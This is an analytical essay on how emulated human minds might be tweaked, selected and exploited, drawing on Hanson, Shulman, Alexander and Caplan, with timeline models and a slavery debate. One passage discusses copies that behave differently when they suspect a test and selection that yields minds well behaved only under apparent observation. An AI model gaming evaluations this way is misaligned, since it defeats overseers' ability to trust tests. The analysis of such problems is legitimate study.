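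Later rounds of trial and error would probably find fewer useful tweaks. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes Hanson's forecast of how developers would make emulations cheaper to run. He expects them to try many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation "stayed sane". They would easily find savings of several orders of magnitude at first, but further savings would quickly become hard to find, and most of the total would come from many small improvements. If tweaks to the mind followed the same pattern, the share of useful candidates would fall as the firm used up the easy ones. Hanson's shortcuts could also accidentally change an emulation's character slightly while leaving it sane, and developers who checked only for sanity would not notice.

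### What could break the procedure

The multiplication above assumes that the tweaks do not interfere with one another. For example, two tweaks might each raise dopamine in the same region, where a small increase improves concentration but a large one impairs it. Under Shulman's procedure, developers should notice such a clash because they test each new tweak on a template that already contains the earlier ones. But they would also discard tweaks that might have helped a later template, unless they retested them. If the hundredth generation developed a strange fault, finding the combination responsible could take a long time, because a hundred accepted tweaks form 4,950 pairs.

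Some harm will appear too late for a one-hour test to detect. A tweak that speeds up drafting might also cause a depression that takes weeks to build. Hanson speculated in 1994 that even unaltered uploads might go crazy in some unknown way after a few hundred or thousand subjective years. Testing each of the 8 surviving tweaks on 1,600 copies for a subjective year would take 12,800 subjective years in total, about seven times as long as the whole first round.

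However, the firm may not need long tests if most of its workers are temporary copies, since a tweak that causes despair after a month would not harm a copy that runs for only a day. The firm could keep its long-lived template unaltered and apply the tweaks to new copies each morning. It would then have to worry about late harm only in the few jobs that require years of continuous memory.

Shulman expects some changes to depend on the peculiarities of the emulation they were tested on, and others to work on unrelated emulations too. He adds that gains from the first kind would favour large groups of related emulations over everyone else. If no changes carried over between clans, each of Hanson's 1,000 leading clans would need its own programme of 16 million trials. Stimulants tend to help people who concentrate poorly the most, so average results from human trials may overstate what an elite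 workaholic would gain.

A copy might also behave differently if it knows it is being tested, especially if low scorers face deletion and it has a symptom to hide. The firm can avoid much of this by grading ordinary work, though that is harder for rare events, such as a chance to steal from a client. Shulman suggests checking loyalty by staging situations and directly observing the emulation's software. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality while inside. A copy restored from a saved state remembers nothing of earlier tests, so it can't learn to recognise them.

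But many rounds of selection could favour copies that are naturally suspicious and behave well whenever something seems odd. Hanson counts this as an advantage, because an emulation that suspects that every unusual situation is a simulation will also be loyal in the real ones. His argument holds only if the simulations are realistic. If real temptations have some detail that the staged ones lack, the firm will have selected copies that behave well only when that detail is absent.

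### What happens to the failures

The procedure would produce many damaged minds. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) reviews the moral problems of the field. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg thinks researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If it would be wrong to let a human patient in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. He fears this could leave many emulation "patients" who use significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. If a tenth of the tweaks in the example above were disabling, the first round alone would leave 1.6 million such patients.

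A rule that let the firm pause and store these copies would cost it much less than one that required it to keep them running. Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", and the article leaves open whether scientists could store them while trying to make a better version.

Consent may solve only part of the problem, even if the lawyer agrees to dangerous trials in advance, knowing that a backup would carry on. Sandberg points out that an emulation restored from a backup suffers only a partial death, losing its memories since the last save. But he leaves open whether even a volunteer should undergo very painful or lethal experiments, which current views on self-experimentation rule out. I think a backup addresses the harm of death better than the harm of suffering. Restoring it doesn't undo an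 hour that a copy spent in agony, and a tweak could leave that copy unable to say that it wants to stop.

### When tweaks add up to a design

Shulman's procedure doesn't require anyone to understand the mind it produces. But the firm deliberately chooses which changes to keep, so the result can still count as a designed emulation if the total change is large enough. The total depends less on the number of tweaks than on whether they push in the same direction.

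Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each tweak moves each of the lawyer's traits by a tenth of the standard deviation between people. For traits the firm ignores, such as her taste in music, upward and downward shifts partly cancel. After 100 tweaks, a typical ignored trait would have moved by about one standard deviation, no more than the usual difference between two strangers. But if the firm is selecting for persistence, every tweak it keeps makes her more persistent, and after 100 tweaks her persistence would be ten standard deviations higher, which is more than any human has ever had.

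This suggests drawing the line roughly six standard deviations above average. If traits follow a normal distribution, about eight people alive today are that far above average on any one trait. An average person would reach that point after 60 tweaks. Until then, the firm could in principle have scanned someone equally persistent instead. Beyond it, the firm could get that much persistence only by altering someone. Firms scan exceptional people, so the lawyer would need fewer tweaks. If she started three standard deviations above average, 30 would take her to the edge of the human range. What psychologists know about persistent people would then be a poor guide to her persistence, although it might still describe the rest of her character quite well.

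Even the rest of her character may not drift as harmlessly as this example assumes. A tweak that made her draft faster and care less about her friends would pass every test of drafting. If many of the changes that help with work did some damage of this kind, the losses would add up instead of cancelling. Since the original lawyer's saved state still exists, the firm could wake her and compare her with her latest successor. No breeder of wheat or sheep could do this with the first generation. But the firm would find the loss only if it tested for it, and it has little reason to test for qualities that don't affect the work.

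## Whether employers would want altered minds

A firm that alters emulations by trial and error has to pay for the trials and deal with the damaged copies. It would do this only if altered minds earned more than unaltered ones. At first it could probably raise output more cheaply by choosing whom to scan and when to copy them.

### What employers can get without altering anyone

Suppose output in a trade follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. A worker five standard deviations above average then produces twice as much as the average worker. About one person in 3.5 million is that good, or some 2,300 people alive today. Many of them have never tried the trade, and others would refuse to be scanned, especially since Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. But an employer needs only one of them, because it can copy the emulation. On Slate Star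 Codex, Alexander gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming jobs with copies of one very smart, hard-working woman.

Copying also makes training cheaper. A lawyer who studies for seven years and practises for 35 spends a sixth of that time learning. If a firm trains one lawyer and makes a million copies, the training cost per copy is negligible, and the firm gets about a fifth more work for its money.

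Restarting workers from a saved state should save even more. Shulman points out that people's output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and that nobody works while asleep. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who is copied after one good night's sleep. Whenever a copy tires, the hospital replaces her with another from the same morning, so no copy ever needs to sleep.

Hanson's figures roughly agree with Shulman's estimate of a severalfold gain on short tasks. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson says mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it at about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore requires six minutes' rest, and a firm that skips the rest by starting a fresh copy gains about 10%. The firm also stops paying for hardware while the worker sleeps or relaxes. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective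 day, so a workforce that does nothing but work would produce about 2.2 times as much per hour of hardware, or 3.3 times as much compared with an eight-hour day. Hanson himself estimates that short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most of this gain comes from not paying for sleep and leisure, rather than from freshness.

Deleting a copy also deletes whatever she learned. Shulman suggests a partial remedy for longer jobs. The lawyer could spend three hours reading the papers for a merger, and the firm could then save her state and start fifty copies, each drafting one clause. Someone would still have to make the fifty clauses consistent.

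With all three methods, the firm gets roughly five times the output of an average lawyer for the same money (2 × 1.2 × 2.2). Ten successful tweaks to the mind that each add 1% would add another 10%. It makes sense for the firm to start with the three methods, because they offer more and don't risk causing insanity.

These methods also remove some of the reasons for altering anyone. A mind that needed no sleep would not be valuable to a firm that restarts its workers instead of letting them sleep. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that emulations who become depressed or lovesick may revert to an earlier version, so nobody has to find a cure. In his 1994 essay, he considered using simulated drugs, or even torture, to change emulations' values. He thought someone would use these methods if they worked, but he suspected that human values were already varied enough to give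 employers what they wanted.

Choosing people works less well when an employer wants several rare qualities at once. If a firm wants someone who is one in a thousand for legal skill, for stamina and for indifference to deletion, and these traits are independent, about eight people in the world qualify. With a fourth, equally strict requirement, it will probably find nobody. A tweak that supplied the missing quality would then be worth a lot. Rival firms can also scan, train and restart people, so once they all do, a firm that wants an advantage will have to look for something else.

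### Alexander's stimulated workers

Alexander expects firms to start altering emulated minds almost immediately. He predicts that tweaks to suppress sexual desire, which takes time and attention, will arrive "about ten minutes" after the era of emulations begins.

One possible alteration is permanent stimulation. Addiction and damage to health limit how people use stimulants today, but neither would matter much to an owner who can reload a backup. Alexander concludes that employers would have no reason not to keep every worker on stimulants at all times. He cites a song by Zack Davis about an emulation who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy while working. In Alexander's version, the firm increases his dose instead of deleting him.

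The other change is control of reward. Surgeons can already stimulate the brain's reward centres with electrodes, and in an emulation this would take a line of code. Alexander thinks that if the boss controlled this stimulation, the worker's condition would be more abject than slavery. Together with stimulants, it could produce people who never have, or want, a thought about anything but their task. He doubts that moral disgust would prevent this, because employers in an economy with few regulations could copy the 1% of people who don't object.

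Control of reward is the most disturbing of these changes, but it might also be the hardest to use well. To improve the lawyer's drafting, an employer has to press the switch when she drafts well, so he has to be able to recognise good drafting. If he rewards speed instead, he will get fast, careless contracts, and if he leaves the switch on all the time, she has no reason to draft anything.

### Whether an hour's work needs a whole personality

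Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks produce more, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, and workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who cultivate relationships and play office politics. Hanson therefore expects employers to repair and repurpose these traits rather than remove them. He cited Alexander himself, who held a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress Alexander's sexuality and keep his mind on the task would make him more productive overall.

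Hanson's point about office politics is weak. It explains why ambitious people play politics, but an employer choosing which mind to copy cares about what the firm produces, and a worker can get ahead of her colleagues without producing more. His other points are reasonable for workers who manage people, win clients or spend months on a difficult problem.

They apply less well to the jobs he expects most emulations to do. He says short-lived copies do most of the work, and many of their tasks take a subjective hour. Fatigue would lower such a copy's output by about 3% on average before the firm replaced her, and she would have no time to fall in love. Her mind might wander to something useful, and she could leave a note about it. But a thousand copies started from the same state would probably notice much the same things, so the firm would need only a few of them to daydream.

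Hanson could defend his view better with one of Alexander's own examples. Alexander describes an employer who gives one long-lived emulation a holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of her each morning, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in excellent spirits. The original's leisure adds only 0.1% to the firm's hardware costs, so removing her desire for leisure, or for sex and romance, would save at most that much. Suppressing these desires would help the firm noticeably only if they distracted her copies during working hours.

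Stimulants might add a little more, though probably less than 2% to 4% for someone already chosen for her concentration. The lawyer would also still be a copy if she took a dose that lasts an hour, since plenty of unaltered people have spent an hour thinking only about their work. An economy could contain billions of such hours and still consist of copied humans, though Alexander might reasonably find it no less bleak.

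The cost of hardware may give employers a larger incentive to redesign minds for short tasks. A lawyer who reads clauses for an hour may have little use for the parts of her brain that control walking or recognise faces. If her firm could switch off a fifth of her brain without harming her work, and she then needed a fifth less hardware, it could run 25% more lawyers on the same machines. Hanson's defence of evolved traits is weakest here, because a brain region that helped our ancestors compete may not help a lawyer read clauses. But finding a fifth that she can do without might take a great many trials.

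### Caplan's slaves

Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about what emulated workers would be like, even if nobody edits their minds. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint, and why owners wouldn't motivate them with pain. In a later post, he predicts that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

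Caplan argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Their makers would decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Self-interested owners would then have only one reason not to treat them as slaves, that they can't tell how much a worker is capable of, and copying would remove it. An owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten the rest with horrible pain unless they match it. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

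Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* and found several arrangements. Under what he calls full control, owners used pain to force specific actions, as in galleys, silver mines and cotton fields. In complex jobs, slaves needed judgement and could easily do damage, so owners more often let them decide the details and keep some of the income. Some slaves used that income to buy their freedom. Hanson expects most emulation jobs to be complex. He concedes that full control might be more efficient in some jobs, and that copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill all of those jobs. He also thinks the low wages he forecasts would leave little profit in owning slaves.

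He adds that slaves have usually been a minority, about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The figure for the South is far too low. The 1860 census counted about a third of the slave states' population as enslaved. Historical proportions are a poor guide here anyway, because slaveholders could not copy a slave or restore him to an earlier state, as would be possible with an emulation.

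In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. Caplan replies that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. For workers who can't quit, he thinks terror works even on complex tasks, and he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He is right about the research, but his example doesn't isolate the effect of terror, because Stalin also gave the leading scientists money, cars and country houses, and Soviet spies had supplied them with the American design.

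Caplan's argument about information is better. Slave owners could not tell a lazy slave from a weak or unlucky one, so they had to offer rewards as well as threats. An owner of emulations could compare a thousand copies that started in the same state. Each copy's output would vary by chance, but the average would not vary much, and if one copy decided to slack, most of the others probably would too. The owner would notice that the whole batch had fallen short of the test copies' results.

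But he could do this only with output he can measure. A reader of Econlib thought slavery might suit cotton picking, where nobody can slack unnoticed, but not work that benefits from creativity or is hard to measure. Another reader had employed a prisoner on work release, who could not safely disagree with him because any complaint would have sent the prisoner back to a real prison. The prisoner was more productive when he later worked there as a free man. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a drawback Caplan leaves out. A terrified lawyer might draft as many clauses as ever but never tell her owner that the deal is a mistake.

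Threats of deletion would also have little effect on a copy who expects to end within the hour. Her owner would have to threaten her with pain instead, and the hardware running her would produce no contracts while he inflicted it.

### Docile people and edited ones

Caplan argues on Econlib that owners of emulations would prefer not to torture them, because docile slaves are more profitable when their owners don't have to spend resources on scaring them into compliance. That is why, he says, slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". He also mentions the many science fiction stories in which humans genetically engineer model slaves, and calls emulation a quicker way to get the same result.

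In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson answers that docility would be such a high priority only if emulations rebelled often and at great cost. He also thinks docility is a poor trait in workers who have to be creative, take the initiative or persuade others. In his reading on slavery, he found no data on how much owners valued docility. In personality research, docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. It also correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, and with low openness, whose effect depends on the job.

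The prices he reports from the American South suggest that buyers did care about something close to docility. They paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, and less for one whose owner had chosen to sell than for one whose owner had been forced to. They presumably suspected that an owner who chose to sell was getting rid of a bad or rebellious worker.

Caplan treats choosing docile people, breaking rebellious ones and engineering new ones as ways to reach the same end, but the three methods would produce different minds. A firm that scans a submissive person gets a mind whose docility is within the human range and that keeps her other traits, including any tendency to worry. Hanson's reply to Caplan works well in this case. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries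 today accept more open ranking and dominance than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand all these people by analogy with ourselves.

A breaker changes a mind through experience. He would need to break a lawyer only once, because her owner could then copy her. But she would still be an unaltered copy, and like other frightened people, she might hide her mistakes or recover her nerve when circumstances changed.

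An editor might go further and try to remove the lawyer's capacity to resent orders while leaving her judgement intact, a combination the firm might not find in any living person. If he succeeded, experience with submissive humans would no longer help the firm predict when she might refuse, or whether she would object to a foolish instruction. Such editing would support Caplan's claim that most emulations would have little human personality, but it requires either an understanding of motives or a long search by trial and error. His main argument needs neither, because it relies on selection. He compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility, but breeders get new genetic variation in every generation. Copies of one lawyer differ only in what has happened to them, so an owner who kept choosing the meekest could not get a copy much meeker than experience can make a person.

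Much of the dispute over Hanson's book depends on this distinction. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports that Caplan checked claims from five random pages and judged the book about 80% wrong. By Hanson's count, Caplan disputed 63% of the claims he assessed, and would have disputed only 31% if he had not thought of emulations as literally robot-like. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that emulations would be robot-like because employers would choose robot-like humans to emulate. But he also thinks such emulations would never disagree with one another and would mind nothing except disappointing their masters. It is hard to think of a human who fits that description, so a firm that wanted such a mind would probably have to make one.

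### Who would pay for a better mind

Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would favour whatever combination of people, tweaks and training is most productive. An unnamed reader on Overcoming Bias explained why this could make research on better minds very profitable. If someone alters an emulation so that it does the same work with 10% less processing power, firms have no reason to use any other. A licence fee of 5% of its wages would still leave them better off, and the researchers would collect 5% of the wages of a whole industry until somebody made a better mind.

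If 10 million emulations work in an occupation at human speed, a 10% saving would free a million emulation-years of hardware every year. A maker that kept half of the saving, or 500,000 emulation-years annually, would recover the cost of 1,800 subjective years of trials in less than two days. Even if a hundred such programmes failed for each one that succeeded, it would recover the total cost in four or five months. In an occupation with only 10,000 emulations, however, it would need more than three and a half years to recover the cost of a single round of trials. Firms would therefore probably redesign minds for the largest and most standard jobs first, and continue to use ordinary copies in small, specialised ones.

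This calculation assumes that the maker can collect its fee. But anyone who gets hold of the file can run it for the price of the hardware. Shulman thinks the incentive for piracy would be greater than ever, because emulated labour would make up much more of a firm's costs than software does today. Patents and copyright might help, but he expects great practical and ethical difficulties in using them to control the reproduction of minds. If the improved emulation copied itself as often as it could, it would also drive its own wages down until almost nothing remained to repay its maker.

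The makers of unaltered emulations would have a similar problem. In 1994 Hanson compared trained uploads to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of another copy to recover their initial spending. He suggested a clan might decide centrally how many copies to make, so individual members could not undercut the rest. He also feared that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. He thought some uploads would want physical skulls that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in. A maker could also keep the file on its own computers and sell only the emulation's work, though it would still have to guard against hackers and its own staff.

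Shulman's solution is a superorganism whose members share stable aims. They would limit their numbers to keep profits high and spend the money on more experiments, without needing a court to enforce this.

The docility Caplan describes would make emulations more attractive to steal. An emulated lawyer who obeys whoever threatens her will obey a thief, who could also use any switch built into her reward centre. An owner worried about piracy would want her to be loyal to him and stubborn with everyone else. That combination is probably rarer than plain submissiveness, so he might have a reason to edit her motives even if he were satisfied with her work.

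## How soon after the first copy designed emulations would appear

Suppose a firm starts selling copies of the emulated lawyer, and a rival brings out a designed lawyer a year later. To human clients, the redesign would seem to have come almost immediately, but a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would have waited 1,000 subjective years for it. Two people may therefore expect designed emulations on the same date, even if one calls that soon and the other calls it late. Calendar time matters to a human who is saving money or drafting a law, but subjective time matters more to anyone forecasting how emulations would live, because they would form their habits and institutions at their own speed.

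### Hanson's year or two

Hanson expects the era of emulations to last a year or two by the calendar. He defined it for Horgan as beginning when emulations are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs and ending when the economy changes again. The first copy could come well before the era begins. In a talk, Hanson allowed up to ten years for the transition into the era. The era also needn't end with designed emulations. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that something else may happen afterwards, "I know not what".

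He gets the figure from past economic growth. By his estimates, the foragers' economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farmers' economy every thousand years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Each era has contained a similar number of doublings. If the pattern continues, the next economy would double about once a month and be replaced by something else within a year or two. The figure is extrapolated from three eras and does not depend on how hard brains are to redesign.

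The typical speed of emulations follows from the same growth rate. In Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, a podcast interview, Hanson says that jobs change about as fast as the economy doubles, so an emulation would want to fit a career of a century or so into one month. To do that, it would have to run at roughly 1,000 times human speed. Much faster emulations would notice delays when dealing with others across a city. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality from up to 15 kilometres apart.

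One of the podcast's hosts suggested that such fast minds would work out how to change themselves almost instantly. Hanson answered that change should be measured by how many times the economy doubles rather than by subjective years. Doubling monthly for a year or two gives 12 to 24 doublings, which would take 180 to 360 years at today's rate. He expects somewhat less innovation per doubling than now, because an emulation economy can also grow by building more workers and machines, but he thinks the difference is within a factor of two. On his view, copies would last the whole era only if brains resisted the equivalent of 90 to 360 years of progress at today's pace, which is a less demanding assumption than resisting one or two thousand years of neuroscience.

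However, the economy's doubling time is an average over every kind of work. Builders and miners have to wait for physical processes. People redesigning emulations would mostly work on software, so they might make much more progress per doubling than everyone else.

Designed minds could also appear well before they matter much. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson notes that the first digital computer appeared about four decades before computers became widespread, and that computers did not change the economy's growth rate at the time. He takes this as weak evidence that the innovations behind the next era may appear in the middle of the emulation era. Today's economy doubles nearly three times in four decades. An economy that doubles monthly would grow by the same factor in less than three months, or about 220 subjective years.

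### A simple model of the research

A rough estimate of the delay needs only three numbers:

calendar years = research needed / (speed × effective number of researchers)

Suppose redesigning a mind takes a million researcher-years, and 10,000 emulated researchers work on it at 1,000 times human speed. If their efforts add up fully, they do 10 million researcher-years of work every calendar year and finish in about five weeks. But researchers duplicate work and wait for one another's results. If output grows only with the square root of their number, 10,000 of them achieve as much as 100 would without these losses, and the job takes ten years.

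The ten-year figure depends on reading "a million researcher-years" as the time one person would need working alone. If it means 10,000 people working for a century, the estimate already includes the losses from crowding. An emulated team of the same size would then finish in five weeks, because it would do the same work faster.

A firm that suffered badly from crowding could also run fewer researchers at higher speed. A hundred researchers at 100,000 times human speed need the same hardware as 10,000 at 1,000 times, if costs rise in proportion to speed as Hanson expects. Under the square-root rule, the smaller group would finish in one year instead of ten. But the computers running each researcher would have to sit within about three metres of one another, and each researcher would live through a century every nine hours. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries,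 so the firm would have to keep replacing its researchers with younger copies, who would need to learn everything their predecessors had found.

Hanson disputes a more extreme version of this arithmetic, about research on AI rather than on emulations, in *Researcher Returns Diminish*. If a thousand average researchers were replaced by a million emulations, each 100 times better than average and a million times faster, progress might seem to speed up a hundred billion times. Applying the square-root rule to the number of researchers still leaves a factor of about three billion, since most of the gain comes from speed and quality. So diminishing returns to headcount alone would not make the research slow. Hanson's argument also requires that the research be enormous, or that something other than thinking hold it up.

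Hanson's evidence on returns to research is also weak. *The Age of Em* cites a paper for the claim that more funding brings much less than proportionate progress. Alexander checked the paper and reports on Slate Star Codex that it relates crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. He objects that private research funding usually has a much larger effect than public funding.

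Nobody knows how much research a redesign would take. It might take a million researcher-years, the equivalent of 50,000 neuroscientists working for 20 years, but the true figure could be a hundred times smaller or larger. Peter McCluskey, whose review on Bayesian Investor questioned how long emulations would stay opaque, raises the possibility that someone could tweak an emulated bonobo until it was more intelligent than a human. He thinks this scenario would require only small changes to Hanson's assumptions, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. If modest changes to an ape's brain could do this, a million researcher-years might be far too high an estimate.

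### Growing teams, scarce hardware and slow experiments

The model above keeps the team at a fixed size, but in Hanson's scenario hardware multiplies quickly, so the team could grow too. The table compares the fixed team with one that starts as a single researcher running at 1,000 times human speed and doubles in size every month.

| Research needed, in researcher-years | Fixed team of 10,000, efforts add up | Fixed team of 10,000, square root | Team doubling monthly, efforts add up | Team doubling monthly, square root |
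|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 hours | 5 weeks | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1 million | 5 weeks | 10 years | 13 months | 2 years |
| 100 million | 10 years | 1,000 years | 20 months | 3 years |

Because the team keeps growing, most of the work gets done in the last few months, so a job 10,000 times larger takes only about three times as long. Most of these times are close to Hanson's estimate of a year or two, but they support it only weakly because he assumed the monthly doubling himself. If factories could double the supply of hardware only once a year, a million researcher-years of work would take 9 years if researchers' efforts simply add up and 17 years under the square-root rule.

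Hardware would be scarcest at the beginning. The fixed team needs as much hardware as 10 million emulations running at human speed, plus more for its experimental subjects. If there were only enough for 10,000 researchers at human speed, the million researcher-years would take a century, even with no loss from crowding.

Physical experiments would add a delay that faster thinking can't remove. Suppose a human team would need a century and would spend 1% of it waiting for tissue to grow or instruments to arrive. Emulations of the team running at 1,000 times human speed would do the other 99 years of work in five weeks, but would still need the year of waiting. A one-week experiment on living cells would feel like 19 years to an emulated researcher at that speed, so her employer would presumably pause her until the results came in.

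Redesigning emulations might need few physical experiments, because once a working emulation exists, developers can test most changes on copies. Even a design that had to grow up from infancy could reach a subjective age of 20 in about a week. Physical experiments would matter more if a cell model turned out to be wrong and developers needed new recordings from living tissue.

### What Hanson and Shulman disagreed about in 2008

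In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman argued on Overcoming Bias about the pace of emulation research. Hanson described a race among dozens of groups, in which the first to make a sane and cooperative emulation would be at most about a year ahead of the others. The groups would then work on making emulations cheaper, and start selling them once they cost well below the wages of some profession. Later, some would try to reorganise emulated minds more thoroughly. Hanson expected the easy gains to be made first, and his experience in AI research led him to think the rest would be very hard.

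Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the leading group's workforce would change completely. Once an emulation cost less to run than a human engineer's salary, the group could use copies of its own engineers. The project might have needed thousands of people to get that far, but it could now employ millions of copies, and only the supply of hardware would limit it. He expressed this as an equation:

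ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here *s* is the number of researcher-years already spent improving emulations, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As research accumulates, each emulation needs less hardware, so *e* rises and research speeds up. Shulman thought that steady doubling would require a very particular relationship between *e* and *s*. He expected that ten times the hardware would lead to "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

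Suppose *e* is proportional to *s* raised to a power *p*. If *p* is 1, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *p* is above 1, each takes less time, until the research reaches some limit that the equation omits. Ten times the hardware makes this happen ten times as fast but does not change *p*. Extra hardware could therefore shorten a ten-year wait to one year, but it could not turn slowing research into an explosion. Hanson's expectation that savings would quickly become hard to find amounts to a guess that *p* would soon be low.

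The equation also assumes that researchers' efforts add up fully. Under the square-root rule, ten times the hardware would speed up research only about threefold.

Hanson objected that Shulman had confused two kinds of cost. A group that uses an emulation for research gives up the fee another firm would have paid for her, so her labour costs more than it appears to. Shulman answered that a group that alone knew a cost-effective design would get a far higher return on research than anyone else. This disagreement matters more for who would lead than for when redesign would arrive, since a firm that rented the emulations could also use them for research.

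Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, agreed that emulated brains would be difficult to modify. But he thought that anyone who could cut their cost as much as Hanson forecast, without driving them insane, could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed.

That reply answers much of the objection. Discovering that certain ion channels can be left out of the lawyer's cells teaches a developer little about how to make the lawyer more patient. But the savings would bring redesign closer by making experiments cheaper. If the cost of running an emulation fell a thousandfold, a budget that had paid for 1,600 test copies would pay for 1.6 million.

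### Which technology arrives last

Developers may have time to experiment on emulations that are still too slow or expensive to sell. How much time depends on whether cheap computers, detailed brain scans or good cell models arrive last. If computers arrive last, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scans do, he expects a narrow transition that people also see coming. If cell models do, he expects a narrow transition that takes people by surprise. He told Future Thinkers that scanning would probably be ready first, which makes computers or cell models more likely to arrive last.

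If computers arrive last, developers could have a long time to experiment. Suppose one year of emulation at human speed costs $1 billion at first, the cost halves every two years, and mass copying begins when it reaches $100,000. Mass copying would then begin after about 27 years. A laboratory spending $1 billion a year could complete 1,800 subjective years of trials, as many as the first round of testing in the earlier example, about eight years before mass copying began. By then, neuroscientists would also have had a whole working brain to study for decades. The first emulated lawyers on the market might already have many tweaks, and unaltered copies might never do much of the world's work.

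Developers' own shortcuts could remove much of that time. If these shortcuts made emulations a thousand times cheaper at the start, the 27 years would shrink to about seven. The researchers would be mostly human for much of this period, because emulated ones would cost too much.

If scanning is the last technology to be ready, cheap computers and good cell models will already exist when someone first scans a whole human brain. Copying could start as soon as the emulation worked, with no long period of expensive prototypes. Developers could, however, have practised on animals before then. Hanson says a human brain is about 1,000 times bigger than a mouse's, so if scanning capacity doubled every two years, mouse brains could be scanned about 20 years before human ones. Experiments on emulated mice might teach developers how to adjust sleep, attention or fear, but they would not show how to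 improve a lawyer's drafting, so much of the research on human minds would begin only when copying did. Unaltered or lightly tweaked copies would then be the only human emulations for roughly as long as that research took.

If cell models arrive last, people would have even less warning. Hanson points out that modellers don't know how close they are to a good model until they have one. Laboratories might have scanned many brains and spent years running emulations that had seizures or never woke up. Then someone would correct the model of one last cell type, and emulations made from the stored scans would start to work. Since computers would already be cheap, the owners could immediately make many copies and run them fast.

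In this case, unaltered copies would probably be the only emulations at first, because nobody would have had a working emulation to experiment on. Neuroscience would also have been the slowest of the three fields, so the research still needed might be unusually large, but there would be plenty of hardware for it. In the table, a hundred times more research adds only about seven months for a growing team whose efforts add up, and 13 months under the square-root rule. Copies might therefore be the only emulations for just a year or two of calendar time, which they would experience as thousands of years.

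The delay between the first copy and the first designed emulation could thus be longest if computing power is the last required technology to arrive, even though unaltered copies would do the least work in that case. The first copy would spend most of those years in a laboratory.

### What law could delay

A government could delay the sale of emulations, and in 2008 Hanson allowed months or years for regulatory approval. But if developers could continue their research during the delay, unaltered copies would have less time on the market before designed emulations appeared.

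A ban on altering emulations would be hard to enforce. Hanson told Future Thinkers that regulation works best when things are made in a large central factory that soldiers can surround. When many people can make something cheaply, prohibition raises its price and creates a black market. Anyone who can run an emulation can also try changing it, so inspectors would have to watch many computers. Hanson says governments would need strong global coordination and surveillance to limit copying, a related problem, and he thinks this would be hard to manage.

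If a ban removed 99.9% of the hardware available for redesign, the fixed team whose efforts add up would need about a century instead of five weeks. But if the remaining hardware doubled every month, illegal researchers would regain the lost capacity in about ten months. A ban could delay them much longer only if it also stopped their hardware from growing.

Governments would have the best chance of regulating emulations if sufficiently powerful computers were the last required technology to arrive, because for years only a few very expensive machines could run an emulation, and officials could inspect them. If cell models arrived last, legislators would probably have no law ready. Emulations running 1,000 times as fast as humans would experience 83 years between the sittings of a human assembly that met once a month.

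Emulated officials could work as fast as the people they regulated. Hanson expects rulers to run at high speed, and police to use temporary copies that search private files, report only violations and then end. Such a copy could check a laboratory's emulations for illegal changes without revealing the laboratory's trade secrets. But even with fast police, keeping a ban in force for one calendar year would mean maintaining it through what the emulations living under it would experience as a thousand years of lobbying, evasion and changes of government.

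## Whether brain-like AI would be designed before any human brain is copied

The delays in the last section are measured from the first copy to the first designed emulation. But engineers might design brain-like AI without starting from a copy, long before anyone can emulate a person. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, separates three routes to human-level AI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the principles of the brain, and emulating a whole brain. If emulation is the slowest route, the first machine minds will be designed, however long the later copies stay unaltered.

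### Why partial knowledge might be enough

An emulation of the lawyer works only if the scan of her brain, the models of her cells and the rules for how her synapses change as she learns are all good enough. Someone building brain-like AI can use whichever parts of neuroscience are ready and invent the rest.

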